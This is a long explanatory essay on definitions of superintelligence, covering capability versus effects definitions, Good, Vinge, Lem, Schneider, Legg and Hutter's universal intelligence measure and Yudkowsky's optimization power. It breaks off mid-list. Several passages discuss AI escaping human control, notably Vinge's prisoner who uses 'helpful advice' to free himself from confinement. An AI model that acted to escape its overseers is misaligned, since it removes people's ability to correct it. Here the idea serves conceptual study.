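# What "superintelligence" means: definitions by cognitive capability and definitions by effects on humanity

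## Three properties the word can refer to

Superintelligence means a mind, usually an artificial one, that surpasses human minds. Philosophers and computer scientists have used the idea since the 1960s to think about machines that did not yet exist. In the 2020s the term entered company announcements, draft laws and, in September 2026, the official vocabulary of the US government. There is no agreed test for superintelligence. Most definitions are based on either capability or effects. Capability definitions depend on how well a system performs cognitive tasks such as reasoning, planning and learning, usually compared with people. Effects definitions depend on the size, speed or irreversibility of the change that a system causes, or could cause, in the human world.

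Everyday use mixes the capability and effects definitions and adds a third idea, that a superintelligence would be beyond our understanding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view that combines all three. Its proponents think nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do once it had escaped human control, yet they tend to forecast that humanity would not survive. In this view, the same system is hard to understand, better than us at thinking, and enormous in its effects. Some future machine may have all three properties, but anyone who accepts that it has one still needs an argument for the others.

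Each of the three properties can occur without the other two, as an octopus, a pocket calculator and the steam engine show. An octopus is hard to understand, because much of its nervous system lies in its arms and nobody has a good account of how it thinks. It is a plausible example of what this subject calls an alien mind, one whose perceptions, reasoning or goals differ so much from ours that we cannot readily understand it. But it does not reason better than people, and human history would have been much the same without octopuses. A pocket calculator is better at long division than anyone alive, but an engineer can explain each step it takes, and a single calculator has no real effect on humanity. The steam engine changed how most of humanity works and travels, but it performs no cognitive task, and a school textbook can explain how it works.

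This is only a point of logic. Perhaps anything that outthinks us by a wide enough margin will also baffle us and remake the world, but that prediction needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger, and that a system can become highly consequential without broad superiority over people.

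Philosophers describe such relations in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, water and oxygen are necessary for human life but not sufficient, since a tank can hold both and contain no people. Birth within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney in the traditional sense. A strict definition aims to give conditions that are both. A strict capability definition therefore makes cognitive superiority necessary and sufficient and leaves open what the system would do to us, while an effects definition leaves open its cognitive profile. Two people using different definitions could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it a superintelligence. If superintelligence is defined as AI that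 can overwhelm humanity, the claim that it is dangerous mostly repeats the definition.

### Breadth of ability

The calculator is a narrow system because it excels in one domain and cannot act outside it. General ability is ability across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. AI with roughly human breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though authors set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth.

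Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten components, including knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and score each out of ten. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with ten for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because ten was the maximum, better mathematics would not have raised its score. The researchers conclude that AI systems of that time had a narrower range of abilities than well-educated people but were far better at some specific tasks. The scale stops at 100, the score for AGI, so it cannot measure ability beyond that of a well-educated adult.

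The meaning of "general" is open to dispute. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the well-educated-adult definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also objects that "cognitive tasks", a phrase in a similar definition, seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. The first objection has some force, because in practice "general" means about as broad as human ability, and so describes humans as much as machines. But this is acceptable in a definition of superintelligence, since the word already compares machines with people.

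### Above whom, and at what

"Super" is Latin for "above", and a thing can only be above something else. Comparative words are less vague than their reputation suggests. People can disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, but they can settle whether he is taller than a woman of 170 centimetres by measuring both. The comparison is a matter of fact once people agree on who is being compared and how to measure them.

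Settling on a scale involves convention, which does no harm because it doesn't change the facts being measured. Everest is higher than Ben Nevis whatever unit we use. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that many scales rest on consensus. For example, people defined the metre by the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and anchored temperature to the freezing and boiling points of water.

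Cognitive ability is harder to compare than height because it has many dimensions. If one mind is better at algebra and another at negotiation, their overall ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets, and people may reasonably disagree about that. But if one mind is better at everything, it ranks higher under any set of weights. This is one attraction of definitions like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which requires performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest.

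According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The humans in the comparison, called the human baseline, might be a median person, the best expert in each field, a large organisation, or humanity as a whole. A system can be far above one of these baselines and far below the next.

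*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a detailed method for setting a human baseline. Researchers would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give people and machines the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. Each system would then get a percentile in each of ten cognitive faculties. A system above the median in all ten performs at least as well as half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten performs at least as well as almost everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A system that outperforms every participant therefore might not outperform every human.

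A scale built on human success rates can show that a system has reached the top of the human range, but not how far above it the system is. That distance is needed to apply a definition that includes a word like "greatly". Romero and colleagues propose scoring a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it, which language models estimate by extrapolating from limited test data. If that share is *p*, the difficulty level is *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where the base B sets the size of a step. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. With about eight billion people alive, a task that exactly one person can do is near level 10. For a task that no one can do, *p* is zero and the formula is undefined.

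### What a system could do and what it has done

Both kinds of definition contain the word "could", which philosophers have found troublesome. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. Its fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions, whereas breaking is an event. According to the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck.

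If the glass were packed in foam, it would not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile, which is why somebody would pack it. Some philosophers say that the packing masks a disposition the glass keeps. Others defend the simple analysis by saying that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Another example in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is a door key, which loses its power to open its owner's front door when the owner changes the lock, even though the metal stays the same. On one view, then, some dispositions depend partly on an object's surroundings.

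Skill at a cognitive task is more like the glass. It depends mostly on how the system works, though someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools, and admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. The power to change the world is more like the key. Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as a function F(**c**, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; η), where **c** stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority people have delegated to it, *k* for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They do not assign numbers to these factors or claim that raising any one of them always raises the risk. Only **c** describes the system's thinking, so a government could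 remove a system's capacity to black out a country by hardening the power grid, without changing the system's code.

Effects definitions therefore come in two versions. The first defines a superintelligence as a system that has transformed the human world, so nobody can identify one until afterwards. The second requires only that the system could do so, and anyone using it must specify the conditions, the system's access and the defences it would face. Even with those specified, the definition leaves open what a system tends to do, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate subject of measurement.

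### Six test cases

A definition is easiest to judge on cases that its author did not have in mind. These six recur throughout, under the same letters.

A program might beat everyone at Go and do nothing else. Its superiority at Go is hardly in doubt, so the only question is whether a superintelligence must have broader abilities. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences as well as the general kind that his main definition describes.

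(b) Nobody understands a certain mind, and it achieves nothing that humans cannot. This case is difficult partly because the second condition is hard to confirm. People who cannot tell what a mind is trying to do cannot easily judge whether it is failing, and tests designed around human abilities might miss what it does well.

(c) A system is better than every human at every cognitive task but is sealed off from the world. It has the full ability and has changed nothing. Whether it "could" change anything depends on whether one takes the seal into account. A system is also not fully sealed if people can read its output. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a model that only produces text may still have substantial influence if people act on what they read.

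(d) A pathogen spreads through every country, or an asteroid strikes. The effects reach all of humanity and may be irreversible, but no thought produces them. Hardly anyone wants to call an asteroid intelligent, but it is hard to say which part of an effects definition excludes it, and whether that part implicitly relies on cognition.

A large corporation can design an airliner, which no single employee could do. Large corporations have long looked superhuman at many tasks compared with one person, but they are average compared with other large organisations. It is also unclear whether a corporation is one mind or an arrangement of many, and whether that should matter to a definition based only on performance.

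(f) Suppose somebody runs a million copies of a system that is only as good as one expert. No copy surpasses the best humans at anything. If the work divides neatly, the copies together can do in a day what would take one expert more than two thousand years. But some work does not divide neatly, and more copies would not help with a proof that needs an idea no expert would ever have. Whether this counts as superintelligence may therefore depend on whether we compare humans with one copy or with the whole collection.

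### What depends on the answer

In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported the warning and added that no universally agreed technical threshold marks the arrival. Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's employer, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Under that definition, good enough tests could confirm or refute the warning, but no test score will settle it if it is about upheaval in human affairs.

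Forecasts have the same problem, though a careful questionnaire can avoid it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted in 2025 but based on a survey from about a decade earlier, asked experts to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed. They then estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. A separate question asked how good or bad the overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. If the survey had defined superintelligence by its effects, the estimates of whether it would arrive would already have contained part of the answer about impact. The separation is still not perfect, because the impact question appears under a heading about superintelligence but its wording supposes only high-level machine intelligence.

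The definition of superintelligence has legal consequences when a ban relies on it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) records that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. The definition in a moratorium's text would determine whether it covers the Go program, the sealed system or the million copies, and who must stop work. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also sets when people can say "we have arrived", and that valuations, regulation and contractual rights can all change at that moment.

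People can also adopt the label without applying any threshold. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The companies that signed a safety accord with him adopted the phrase, but none claimed that its models had reached superhuman level, according to El Español's *Qué es la Superinteligencia* (2026). The day after the signing, the US standards agency, NIST, modified its general page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The description of the picture at the top of the page still refers to "different areas of AI".

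## Minds beyond understanding and machines beyond human intellect, 1961–1993

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "superintelligence" to about 1822, long before computers. According to a history of the word on a University of Nottingham blog, its meaning moved from the divine to the spiritual and only then to the computational. The earliest use in English news reported in that history is from 1977, in connection with *Michaelmas*, a science-fiction novel by Algis Budrys. By then, two ideas that people now attach to the word already existed, with little contact between them: a mind that nobody can interpret, and a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking.

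### Lem's ocean and Sloman's space

*Solaris* (1961), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, is the best-known portrayal of a mind that humans cannot interpret. In the novel, an ocean that appears to be alive covers most of a distant planet. Generations of scientists have catalogued the shapes that rise from it without agreeing on what any of them is for. After the crew of a research station bombard it with X-rays, the ocean sends them living copies of people from their memories. The narrator's visitor is a copy of a woman whose suicide he blames on himself. The copies torment the crew, but nobody finds out whether the ocean means them as a gift, an experiment or an attack, or whether it means anything at all.

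Lem's ocean resembles case (b), the mind that nobody understands and that achieves nothing beyond human ability, but it also steadies the planet's orbit around two suns, which no human engineer could do. The ocean might do this without thought, as people regulate their body temperature. To count something as an intellectual achievement, we need some idea of what the mind was trying to do. Lem's scientists have none, so they cannot rank the ocean above or below themselves.

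In *Golem XIV*, published in parts between 1973 and 1981, Lem describes a computer that is clearly more intelligent than humans. The American military builds it to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and instead lectures scientists on the defects of the human species. It describes a ladder of possible intelligences with gaps between the rungs, and eventually it stops talking to people. Golem is hard to understand because its intellect exceeds ours, but the ocean in *Solaris* may be hard to understand without being more intelligent than we are.

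The British computer scientist Aaron Sloman rejected the idea of ranking minds on a single scale in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to the science writer Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length, Sloman wanted to replace the search for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed classifying minds by what they can and can't do, including internal behaviour such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. He expected the result to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", with many extremes instead of two and many breaks between kinds of system. Thermostats would lie near one of the extremes. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he still urged researchers to study many kinds of minds, not only those of adult humans.

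In a space like this, a mind can be far from ours without being superior to it. It might be better than us at everything, better at some things and hopeless at others, or able to do things for which we have no names. Only the first of these is plainly above us. Clear superiority could also be quite rare. If minds varied independently in ten abilities, the chance that one randomly chosen mind would beat another at all ten would be one in 1,024. Real abilities are probably not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but the correlation would have to be very strong before minds could be ranked on a single scale.

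*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) later treated all minds as software and offered a proof that there are infinitely many of them. The proof doesn't settle whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, since the whole numbers are also infinite and can be ranked that way. Sloman's claim about the number of dimensions is the one that matters for that question, and so for the word "super".

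### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines surpassing human intellect came from people who had worked with the first computers. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Irving John Good, a statistician who had been Turing's colleague during the war, developed the idea into an argument.

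Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that the human form took only a million of them. He concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably go on to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at this stage, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever made. He guessed the date would be 1978.

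*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished it in May 1964, according to his own note, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
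2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

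The definition ends with step 1, and everything from step 3 onwards is about what such a machine could do or would bring about. Step 3 follows from the two steps before it. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine without help, and it is a far better designer than they are, it can presumably design something better than itself. But the explosion in step 4 also requires that the improvements keep coming and do not shrink too fast. Suppose the machine's first successor is better by 10 points on some scale, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20, so intelligence levels off even though every machine designs a better one.

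In the 1962 chapter, Good allowed that machines might reach a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for work such as information retrieval, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the volume raised a separate doubt, that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence, and gave psychical research as his example.

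The proviso about docility in step 5 is important, but the passage appears without it in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The definition doesn't require docility, so two machines could be equally ultraintelligent even if only one left people in charge. The same collection includes Good's prediction that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". If a government locked the first ultraintelligent machine in a vault and society was not transformed, Good's prediction would be wrong, but the machine would still meet his definition.

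The sealed system of case (c) therefore meets Good's definition. The Go program fails it because Go is only one intellectual activity among many, and an asteroid fails because it has no intellectual activities. A baffling mind that achieves nothing new fails too. The large corporation comes closer, since Good compares his machine with any single person and not with a group. It still fails, partly because it is not a machine and partly because a committee surely does not far surpass the best individual at some intellectual activities, such as writing a great poem.

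The million copies of one expert are harder to classify. Good had remarked in 1962 that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or several. Counting the copies as one machine makes them more likely to qualify, but together they would still have to far surpass the cleverest person at everything, including the proof that needs an idea no expert would have.

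Good's definition does not mention whether people can understand the machine. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of how the brain works would partly explain its behaviour. He forecast that later machines, designed by earlier ones, would be beyond his understanding, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In a note in the 1962 chapter, Good observed that people tend to say a machine has made a "judgement" when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such decisions to result from reinforcement, or training by reward and punishment. But training can produce bad decisions that are just as hard to follow as good ones, so this use of "judgement" is a poor guide to how well a machine thinks.

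### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) joined the two ideas. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides computer programs, he considered large networks that "wake up" together with their users, people linked very closely to computers, and biologically improved brains as possible routes to it.

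Vinge's argument depends on speed. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than ours would speed up progress again, and they would also create still greater minds in even less time. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

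In Vinge's account, superhuman intelligence causes a future that people cannot foresee. Ordinary technology would not bring about a Singularity, however large its effects. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches. In one passage he imagined a future in which computers become very powerful but nothing ever wakes up. People would probably see it as a golden age, but he did not count it as a Singularity.

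On the same ground, Vinge distinguished his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, whom popular accounts often credit with it. In a 1958 tribute, a year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanisław Ulam paraphrased a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge quotes the passage and comments that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. A blogger who writes as Socrates (2025) holds in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* that von Neumann "quietly laid the conceptual groundwork", which suggests stronger evidence than this.

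Von Neumann lectured in 1948 on whether an automaton could build another more complicated than itself, a precursor to Good's step 3. He did not coin "superintelligence", which was in use before he was born. Ulam's recollection shows at most that von Neumann once used "singularity" in a conversation about technology, in a sense that Vinge later changed.

Vinge distinguished two ways of being superhuman. One, "weak superhumanity," is a mind like ours running much faster. He imagined a prisoner confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's time would be about half a minute of theirs. Vinge argued that, given years to think, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free. He used the example against the engineer Eric Drexler, who hoped to confine superhuman machines physically and use their results safely.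 The example also applies to the sealed system, since people would have little reason to build one and then take no advice from it.

"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of the mind, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog whose brain was sped up until it had lived through a thousand years of "doggy living" would gain a single human insight, and he evidently thought not. The dog would only have more of the thoughts that dogs already have. The same doubt applies to a million copies of one expert, who would also have more thoughts of a familiar kind, though in parallel rather than in sequence as a fast mind would.

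A weakly superhuman mind would be perfectly intelligible if somebody slowed it down. We would struggle to predict its actions only because it did so much. Vinge believed that the stronger kind was the better guide to the future, and he mostly described how strange it would be. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self would grow or shrink to suit the problem. These traits might help a mind solve harder problems, but they are not themselves that ability. They make the machine that surpasses human intellect also a mind that humans cannot understand.

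Vinge argued that superior minds would make the future unpredictable. It does not follow that whatever we cannot predict or understand is superior, though some later readers have used unpredictability as a test in this way. Many other things are also hard to predict, including the weather and the roll of a pair of dice. Vinge himself came close to this inference when he endorsed the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes "when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Taken as a definition, that would make our failure to comprehend a mind the measure of its greatness.

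Discussions of what people might fail to understand also shift between the future of the human world and the new minds themselves. Vinge was writing about the future of the human world when he said that our models would have to be discarded. Members of the Extropians mailing list debated his idea with him five years later, and *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) opens with a post about whether posthumans themselves would be understandable. The answers could differ, because somebody might follow a mind's reasoning and still have no idea what a world full of such minds would be like in fifty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant, later argued that one can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it.

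### Superintelligent aliens

The philosopher Susan Schneider has applied the idea to life on other planets, where minds might be expected to be both strange and highly capable. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020, first published in 2016), she argues that the greatest intelligences in the universe may well be "postbiological". Her term covers both artificial minds that grew out of biological civilisations and biological minds that became superintelligent through biological enhancement alone. She describes superintelligent AI as smarter than humans in every respect, including scientific reasoning and social skills, much as Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998.

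Her argument has three parts. First, the Earth is fairly young, so the oldest civilisations could be billions of years older than ours. Second, judging by human experience, the change from biological to postbiological intelligence may take only a few hundred years. Third, artificial minds have large physical advantages. Neurons peak at about 200 hertz while transistors run at gigahertz, millions of times faster, and computers don't have to fit inside a skull. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation lasts a million years after inventing computers and becomes postbiological in the first 300. A visitor who came at a random moment in that million years would have a 0.03% chance of arriving before the change was complete.

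The argument depends only on the aliens' ability and age. Their being alien matters only because they may have had more time, and Schneider makes the same forecast about the Earth. Her weakest premise is that the transition takes a few hundred years. She grants that humanity is the only example we have, but humanity has not yet made the transition, so it is not really an example of how long it takes.

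Schneider brings in alienness when she discusses danger. She describes the control problem as that of controlling an AI "that is both inscrutable and vastly intellectually superior to us", but goes on to show that these two properties need not occur together. Some early superintelligences might have designs roughly modelled on biological brains. We might understand these in outline, and they might keep familiar goals such as survival and reproduction. Others could soon change into something unrecognisable by improving themselves. Both kinds would be superintelligent by her description.

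Her case against deliberately signalling to other civilisations draws on both properties. An extraterrestrial AI might have goals that conflict with those of biological life, and it would have vastly superior abilities and far greater durability to pursue them. The conflict of goals is most closely related to alienness, but it is not enough to support the argument alone, because unfamiliar goals are alarming only in proportion to their owner's ability to pursue them. Bacteria have nothing like our goals either, and nobody suggests that we should hide from bacteria on other planets.

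Schneider adds that a superintelligence might have no conscious experience. Consciousness in humans goes with new tasks that need slow attention, and it might be inefficient for a system that had mastered everything. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) extends Sloman's space to extraterrestrial and artificial minds and similarly asks how consciousness is distributed through it. A mind with no inner life would be stranger to us than any octopus, but it could score exactly the same on cognitive tasks as a conscious one.

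Schneider also doubts that we would recognise a very advanced superintelligence if we met one. It might blend in with natural features of the universe, and she mentions the astronomer Caleb Scharf's speculation that it could be in dark matter itself. Astronomers would then be in much the same position as Lem's scientists above the ocean, except that Schneider stipulates that the mind in her example is superior, while Lem's scientists have to work this out from what they can see.

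## Telling a capable mind from a merely strange one, 2007–2008

The scientists in *Solaris* cannot tell whether the ocean is highly intelligent or just a natural process. To find out, they would need a measure of ability that works on a mind nobody understands. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists then working in Switzerland and Australia, published one in December 2007, a formula that scores any agent by its success across an enormous range of tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed another in a series of blog posts in October 2008, based on how unlikely an agent's success would be by chance.

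Both measures are based only on a mind's results, not on how it works, so they are directly relevant to case (b), the mind that nobody understands and that achieves nothing beyond human ability.

### A score for any agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

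To make this precise, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The player learns the aim of the game from the reward, as a dog learns from treats, so the method can be used on an agent with which we share no language.

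The score adds up the agent's success in every environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
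- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
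- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, when an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, even though a more complex polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

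None of the symbols refers to people. An IQ score compares a person with a population, but an agent would have the same Υ if humans had never existed. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. They call AIXI a "super intelligent agent", so their "super" refers to the top of the scale rather than to a human baseline. No computer could run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

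The formula has no term for understanding either. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and so appears to converse in Chinese without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent's understanding matters only as far as it affects performance. They say the same about a machine that looks up all its answers in an impossibly large table. Whether we understand the agent is a separate question that does not affect the score.

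Narrow systems score poorly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it fails at everything except chess, even extremely simple tasks. The Go program in case (a) would score poorly for the same reason.

### Two agents and three environments

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents with the following success rates.

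| Environment | Weight | Agent A's success | Agent B's success | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| Total | | | | 0.6625 | 0.5625 |

A ranks higher, although B is nine times as successful in the third environment. If the first two environments are guessing games and the third is a realistic model of how epidemics spread, humanity has much more reason to care about B. The weights do not reflect what matters to humanity or anyone else.

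The weights do not quite reflect difficulty either. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing would succeed in it. The third environment in the toy case is the most complex by definition, but it is the hardest only in the sense that A does so badly there.

The ranking also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs we use to measure complexity. A program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. On a machine that swapped the weights of the first and third environments, A would score 0.3625 and B 0.675. Legg and Hutter expect such changes to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the problem. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure is unbiased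 only if the reference machine is constrained in some way.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments by simplicity. This is a fair criticism of ranking A above B, because someone who cared mostly about epidemics could defend quite different weights.

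For case (b), however, the weights don't matter. If a strange mind achieves nothing that humans cannot, then humans do at least as well as it does in every environment, and its total score cannot exceed ours. Strangeness itself doesn't affect the score, so a mind that beat us in every environment would score higher than us even if we never understood anything it did.

Nobody can calculate the score Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. To estimate it, Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and weighting the results by approximate complexity.

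A low result on such a test could be misleading, because the test assumes that the agent wants the reward. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar problem with animals. We can't tell a rat what its task is, so when it fails, it is hard to know whether it couldn't solve the problem or hadn't worked out what the problem was. Rats also learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. Lem's ocean might score close to zero because it ignored our rewards. To judge a mind like that, we would need to know how well it achieves its own goals.

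### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky's measure starts from the agent's own goals. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he asks what he expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for either player, the best one he can find himself. But he predicts different endings to the game. The more strongly he believes that Kasparov is better, the more probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

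A better player's moves have to be at least somewhat unpredictable. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player can still predict the result of the game.

Yudkowsky's everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He can make this prediction without knowing where they started, but only if he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there. If a road were closed, the friend would still get him to the airport by another route.

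Unpredictable moves alone are very weak evidence of a capable mind. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, published on 24 October 2008, the day before the airport example, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that picks chess moves at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. He is therefore exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as he is about Kasparov's. But the machine plays much worse, because it sometimes makes terrible moves that Kasparov would avoid. An opponent who moved completely at random would be even less predictable, and almost anybody could beat it.

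This is a good reason to reject the idea, which Vinge came close to accepting, that we can judge a mind's greatness by our failure to understand it. A brilliant player and a random one can baffle us equally, but we can tell them apart because we know they are supposed to be trying to win and can see who does. If a visitor from another planet sat down at the board, and we did not know whether it wanted to win, to lose or to arrange the pieces in a pleasing pattern, we could predict neither its moves nor the result. A merely alien mind leaves us in this position, with no reason yet to call it capable.

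Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, writes that an AI can be unpredictable because it is smarter than us or because it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle. In the second case, it may be less competent than a human overall. He suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be seen as examples of the second case.

### Success in bits

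Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the idea into a number. It requires two things, a list of the possible outcomes, with some measure of how common each kind is, and the agent's preference ordering, which ranks those outcomes from best to worst. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the outcome that the agent achieved.
2. Work out what fraction of all the possible outcomes are at least as good by the agent's own preferences.
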